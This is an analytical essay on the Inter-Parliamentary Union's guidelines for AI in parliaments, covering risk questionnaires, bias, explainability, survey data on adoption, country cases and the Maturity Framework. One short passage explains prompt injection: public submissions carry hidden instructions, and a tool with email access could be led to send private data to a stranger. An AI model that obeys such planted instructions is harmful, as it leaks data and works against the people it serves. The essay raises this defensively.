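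The IPU refers to a "risk score" that results from its risk questionnaires, but the samples appear to have no points or weights for the questions and no threshold for an unacceptable risk. Two parliaments could therefore give identical answers about the submissions tool and reach opposite decisions. The IPU would probably reply that these are only samples and that each parliament should apply its own policy and appetite for risk. That is a fair reason to leave out a threshold, but staff would still benefit from one worked example of how to turn answers into a score.

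The IPU says that fair decisions presuppose "bias-free data and algorithms", and that data for legislative systems should contain no bias regarding party ideology. This may be impossible, because parliamentary debates consist largely of partisan argument, and a record that left it out would be inaccurate. Public submissions are also one-sided, since people write them to persuade. In other passages the IPU refers to minimising and monitoring bias, which staff can do.

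The demand that all AI output be explainable is also too strong. The IPU concedes elsewhere that systems become harder to explain as they grow more complex, and that the training of generative AI may not be transparent. A clerk can read a submission and tell whether it belongs under "rent control", but it is much harder to establish why a large language model put it there. The IPU also requires experts to validate the output, which is the more useful safeguard for generative AI.

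### AI agents

The Guidelines do not mention AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The nearest references are a description of full automation and a single security point about preventing the hijacking or misuse of "more autonomous AI systems". This omission matters now because agents are much more capable than they were in December 2024, when the Guidelines were published.

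If the submissions tool could also email people for clarification and publish its results on the committee's website, a mistake could reach the public before any clerk saw it. Human-in-the-loop oversight would require a clerk to approve each of these actions, but the IPU does not discuss which actions a system may take alone or how to limit its access to other systems. Some of the IPU's general security advice would help. It recommends keeping audit logs and giving each user only the access they need, and a parliament could limit an agent's access in the same way.

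Submissions can also contain hidden instructions to the AI model, a technique called prompt injection. The IPU does not include this among the nine common attacks it describes, but it does recommend training technical staff to guard against "adversarial prompts". The danger is greater when the tool can do more. A tool that only sorts text might misplace a submission, while one with access to email might send private data to a stranger.

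### Adapting the advice

The IPU generally answers such criticism by saying that parliaments should adapt the Guidelines. In *Inter-parliamentary cooperation for AI*, it expects each parliament to do so in its own way and suggests that parliaments could expand and update the text together. Its *AI in parliament resources* also points to newer material, including the Maturity Framework, which emphasizes generative AI.

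Adapting the guidelines is a reasonable answer for a large parliament with its own lawyers and data specialists. It is less convincing for a small one, because adapting the text takes expertise, and the IPU says that parliaments working alone may at first lack the skills to introduce AI safely. The full scheme includes a governing body, an ethics committee, a data protection officer, and an owner and a steward for each dataset. The IPU recognises that small parliaments will not have all these posts and recommends adding the duties to existing jobs. However, it does not say which roles and checks a parliament with only two IT staff, for example, could safely omit. Such a parliament could start with one responsible manager and a short policy, and use the authorisation questionnaire for every project.

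## How do parliaments use AI, and have the guidelines made a difference?

Most of the parliaments that answer the IPU's surveys now use AI, often without rules for it. At least one, Spain's Senate, has used an IPU tool to review its own practice, but there is little evidence that the Guidelines led parliaments to adopt rules they would not otherwise have adopted.

### What the 2026 survey measures

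Preliminary data from the World e-Parliament Report 2026 showed that 88% of parliaments were using AI, according to the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), which summarizes a meeting the Parliamentary Data Science Hub held in Rome in May 2026. The IPU published the final World e-Parliament Report six months after the meeting.

The figure includes ad hoc use as well as official systems. In the IPU's *World e-Parliament Survey* (2025), parliaments could report use by the institution, ad hoc use by members, and ad hoc use by staff. A parliament where only a few clerks use a chatbot could therefore correctly report that it uses AI.

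The 118 respondents come from 89 countries, so about 100 national parliaments did not answer. The IPU estimates that the 77-question questionnaire takes five to ten hours to complete, time that a parliament with two IT staff may not have. Parliaments with little to report also have less reason to take part. If half of the parliaments that did not answer used AI, the worldwide share would be about 68%.

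Self-reporting could also understate AI use. The IT department often fills in the form. It knows which systems it runs but can only guess what MPs do on their own phones. Some parliaments that answered "no" or "don't know" probably have unofficial users too.

The IPU asked about 19 tasks, from drafting bills and checking whether they are constitutional to sorting email and answering citizens' questions. For each task, parliaments could report a tool in regular use, a pilot project or neither. These answers are a better guide to official use than the 88% figure, because a clerk using a chatbot on their phone would not count as either a pilot or a tool in regular use.

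### Rich and poor parliaments

The previous edition, the IPU's *World e-Parliament Report 2024* (2024), drew on 115 parliaments or chambers in 86 countries and already found a significant increase in the use of AI. The two samples are almost the same size but may include different parliaments, so the difference in results could partly reflect which parliaments responded.

In 2024, 68% of respondents had a multi-year digital strategy and 73% had a formal modernisation programme, but IPU (2024) warned of a growing digital divide between rich and poor parliaments. The Rome summary suggests that the divide extends to AI. For parliaments in developing and smaller countries, the main obstacle is a lack of skills and staff, followed by a lack of money. The IPU says the least digitally mature parliaments have "near-zero AI governance structures".

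Such parliaments would find the Guidelines hardest to carry out. Parliaments further up the scale are also short of staff, since only a few have created posts for AI and most have added the work to existing jobs.

### Use without rules

Officials from 23 parliaments attended the Rome meeting. The hub describes itself as a group of advanced parliaments, yet participants reported that much of their AI use was "informal, undeclared and ungoverned". Some MPs were buying AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any contract their parliament had negotiated, and several parliaments then found themselves responsible for the purchases.

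Official tools had problems too. An AI office assistant with access to unpublished committee papers could include their contents in text it wrote for someone else, which might break parliamentary rules. Staff could label such papers so that the software ignored them, but this works only if they label every document consistently. Another parliament had to find and test a new model at short notice after a company switched off the one the parliament was using.

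The participants largely agreed that banning unapproved AI tools, or "shadow AI", does not work, as the Guidelines had argued in 2024. They went further than the Guidelines by treating shadow AI as a sign that the official tools do not meet people's needs. One institution set up approved connections through which unofficial systems could use AI models, which brought those systems inside its tested infrastructure.

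The European Parliament has also chosen to supply AI tools. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* that in July 2026 it was about to introduce its own platform with secure access to several models, including Meta's Llama, Mistral Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Offering models from several suppliers would make it easier to cope if one disappeared.

### The order of reform

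The 2026 report recommends that parliaments deal with governance first, then data, then technology. At the World e-Parliament Conference in Brussels that November, Unathi Thosago, the chief information officer of South Africa's parliament, disagreed and argued for working on all three together so that a parliament does not fall behind in any of them.

Beatriz Rey, a researcher who writes about the modernisation of parliaments, agrees with Thosago on AI. In *Governance, Data, Technology* (2026), Rey points out that AI can digitise old records and label bills consistently, so a parliament that waited for its data to be ready would give up a tool that could get the data ready sooner.

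That is a good objection to a strict sequence, but parliaments still need some rules at the start. Labelling old public debates is a low-risk project that a parliament could begin with a short policy. Before giving an AI assistant access to staff email, however, it has to know which messages are confidential.

### Brazil, Italy and Mauritius

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has one of the longest-running programmes. Its suite of AI tools, Ulysses, dates from 2018. Ulysses routes MPs' drafting requests to the right specialists, compares bills, transcribes proceedings and groups comments from the public.

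All four functions fit the Guidelines' central rule that AI should support human judgement, but some are easier to check than others. A specialist who receives the wrong drafting request can pass it on, and an editor can compare a transcript with the recording. Errors in grouping comments are harder to notice, because the Chamber uses the tool to spare staff from sorting every comment. The Guidelines' advice on sampling, bias and organised campaigns is most useful for this function.

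Italy's Chamber of Deputies has a code of conduct for generative AI, which fits the IPU's advice to set rules instead of banning the technology. The Chamber presented three generative tools in 2025. Norma helps staff with legislative research, MSE helps MPs draft amendments, and DepuChat answers the public's questions about MPs' work. MSE is the most sensitive under the Guidelines, which urge extreme caution with core legislative systems. An MP can read a drafted amendment before tabling it, but a small change of wording can alter its legal effect, so a lawyer should check it too.

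The National Assembly of Mauritius, a smaller parliament, began with a framework that sets out roles, risk management and ethical principles, according to the IPU's *Innovation Tracker Issue 26*, a quarterly bulletin unrelated to the policy tracker. The Assembly then introduced a generative AI portal and a system that transcribes debates for Hansard, the official record. It is also testing access in English, French and Mauritian Creole.

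AI transcription is meant to save typing and leave staff more time for quality control. This is close to what the Guidelines call job deepening, and the Assembly's work follows the order the IPU recommends. However, Mauritius had the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) as a key partner, and many small parliaments don't have that support.

Bahrain's upper house, the Shura Council, also uses AI to transcribe recorded sessions, and India's parliament planned to run a new verbatim transcription system live from its next session. India's parliament already offers AI interpretation in all 22 of the country's scheduled languages. The IPU's accounts of these systems give no error rates or hours saved. A parliament deciding whether to adopt a similar system would need those figures, especially for languages with little training data, such as Mauritian Creole.

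### Use cases and case studies

The use cases published with the Guidelines give parliaments ideas, but a use case alone is not evidence that a system worked. The IPU later added case studies that parliaments had prepared for their own purposes and then shared. The IPU says the material should help other parliaments "plan, develop and measure" their use of AI.

Parliaments decide what to share, so successes are likely to be overrepresented. The Rome meeting was also meant to cover failures and obstacles, and its agenda included updates to shared guidelines and more case studies. An account of a cancelled project would be particularly useful to a small parliament considering the same purchase.

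### The Maturity Framework

Andy Williamson, who co-edited the Guidelines, wrote the Maturity Framework with contributions from parliaments including those of Bahrain, Brazil, Canada, the United Kingdom and Zambia. As set out by Williamson (2025), in *Maturity Framework for AI in Parliaments*, it has six levels and four areas:

| Level | Governance | Technical capability | Organisational capability | Democratic impact |
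|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Ad hoc | No policies | Some unsupported use | Not considered | Not considered |
| 1: Initial | Basic structure, first policies | Review of infrastructure, basic data rules | Basic training | Basic democratic values considered |
| 2: Emerging | Full ethical framework, systematic risk management | Pilots, security protocols | Specialist skills, internal champions | Controlled improvements to administration |
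| 3: Implementation | Enforcement, open reporting | Wider use, custom systems | Skills across departments | Better public engagement, support for legislation |
| 4: Integration | Adaptive rules, real-time monitoring | Advanced integration, prediction | Embedded expertise | Better decisions |
| 5: Leadership | Global standard-setting | Emerging technology, autonomous systems | Research capability | Democratic innovation, global influence |

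A parliament assesses itself by having staff answer questions about each area, such as how comprehensive the AI policies are or how much staff know about AI, and compare their answers with the descriptions of the levels. They can also track figures such as the number of AI applications in use, AI literacy test scores, and costs against benefits. The assessment doesn't use a points total, and a parliament can move up a level without meeting every criterion.

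Williamson recommends scoring the four areas separately, because a parliament may have Level 4 technology but Level 2 governance, and an average of 3 would hide that gap. The Framework also says that not every parliament needs to reach the highest level. Level 1 is a modest target for small parliaments, consisting of a basic structure, initial policies and some training.

The scores are less suitable for comparing parliaments. Two parliaments could interpret "comprehensive" differently, and no outside body is required to check their answers. The IPU acknowledges that the Framework is not a formal assessment tool. Some of its measures could also mislead a parliament about its own progress. One counts AI applications regardless of whether they are useful. The highest level includes influence abroad, which does little for a parliament's own citizens.

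### Evidence that parliaments use the IPU's advice

The clearest example of uptake is Spain's Senate, which applied the Framework and found that strong technical progress could hide significant gaps in governance and democratic impact, according to the IPU's *Issue 25*. This gave the Senate something to act on. But staff from Spain's parliament had also helped write the Guidelines, so the parliament was already familiar with the IPU's work.

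The Mauritius Assembly's framework may reflect the Guidelines' influence, but the evidence is weaker. It covers roles, risks and ethics, as the Guidelines advise. However, many other documents on AI in public institutions cover the same topics, and UNDP could have recommended the same approach.

Other parliaments have produced their own documents on AI. The website *Parliamentary showcase* lists a paper on New Zealand's approach and British guidance for MPs and peers, which committees of both Houses considered. COSAC, the conference of EU parliaments' European affairs committees, has also surveyed how parliaments use AI. Its *45th Bi-annual Report* (2026) has a chapter on the subject and an annex with the parliaments' complete replies, so readers can see how each one describes its tools and rules, which percentages alone cannot show. A policy that cited the Guidelines would be direct evidence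 that its drafters had read them, but not that staff had changed how they worked.

The IPU could have collected such evidence in its own survey. It asked parliaments whether they had an AI policy, a steering group or a process for assessing risks, and whether they knew of the Centre for Innovation in Parliament. It did not ask whether they had read or used the Guidelines, though the answers would have shown at least how widely the Guidelines were known.

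The Rome findings suggest that any effect has been limited so far. Seventeen months after the Guidelines were published, experienced parliaments still described widespread AI use without rules, which shows that publishing advice was not enough. This doesn't prove that the Guidelines failed, because governance may have improved while AI use grew even faster.

### Why influence is hard to show

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies helped write the Guidelines after years of work on Ulysses. Where the Chamber's practice matches the Guidelines, they may simply describe what it was already doing. The same may be true of other parliaments whose staff contributed, including Italy's and the European Parliament. Good practice is easiest to find in these parliaments, but it is also the weakest evidence that the Guidelines had an effect.

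The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British public body that supports democracy abroad, offered this advice five months before the IPU, in 40 guidelines published in July 2024. Both publications are called *Guidelines for AI in parliaments*, so a parliament that cites the title could mean either one.

Fotis Fitsilis of the Greek parliament, Jörn von Lucke of Zeppelin University in Germany and Franklin De Vrieze of WFD edited WFD's earlier guidelines, working with parliamentary staff and academics. WFD therefore drew more on outside research than the IPU, which relied almost entirely on parliamentary staff.

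WFD arranges its 40 recommendations in six groups, from ethical principles to training. The IPU has only 14 guidelines, but each is a chapter, and some include procedures such as the risk questionnaires. WFD's format suits a committee that wants a list of principles to adopt, while the IPU's is more useful to the staff who then choose and run a project.

The IPU and WFD guidelines overlap a great deal in substance. WFD also wants strict policies to guide parliaments' adoption of AI, and both texts cover ethics, security, oversight and training. A parliament that adopted rules on all four in 2025 could have taken them from either document, from national rules for the public sector, or from a neighbouring parliament. A researcher would need to compare drafts or interview the people who wrote the rules to separate these influences.

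### Criticism from researchers

Political scientists Bromo, Gambacciani and Pinto, who are editing a special journal issue on AI in parliaments, warn in *Call for Papers on Artificial Intelligence in Parliament* that AI could weaken the chain of accountability between citizens, their representatives and the laws they pass if it makes it unclear how a parliament reached a decision or who was responsible. They also see possible benefits, since AI could increase parliaments' capacity for analysis and reduce governments' advantage over them.

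The Guidelines give the usual answer on accountability, that named people remain responsible. But Rey sees a gap in the IPU's 2026 report, which mostly assigns responsibility for AI to staff. She argues that elected members should help decide on tools for legislative research, drafting and communication with voters, because those tools affect members' own work. The report acknowledges that accountability "remains largely unaddressed".

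Rey is right about this. IT staff can judge whether a drafting tool is secure, but voters cannot remove them if the tool distorts the law. MPs should decide which parts of legislative work a parliament may hand to AI and answer publicly for that choice, though they don't need to approve every software update.

PSA Parliaments (2026), a group of political scientists who study legislatures, worries that parliaments are moving too slowly. It argues that governments often adopt AI early to design and enforce policy, while parliaments struggle to scrutinise the tools. It adds that many parliaments' data and systems are too fragmented for modern analysis, which could shift more power to the executive. This is a strong argument for building skills and putting records in order, but a weaker one for using AI in every part of a parliament's work, since an MP can question a minister about a government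 algorithm without having an AI system draft the question.

The Rome participants warned that AI is taking over many of the routine tasks that help junior staff learn procedure. A parliament that automates summaries and first drafts may save time now but later have fewer clerks who can spot mistakes in them. The Guidelines' safeguards depend on people who know the work well enough to correct AI output, so parliaments may have to keep some routine tasks for training.
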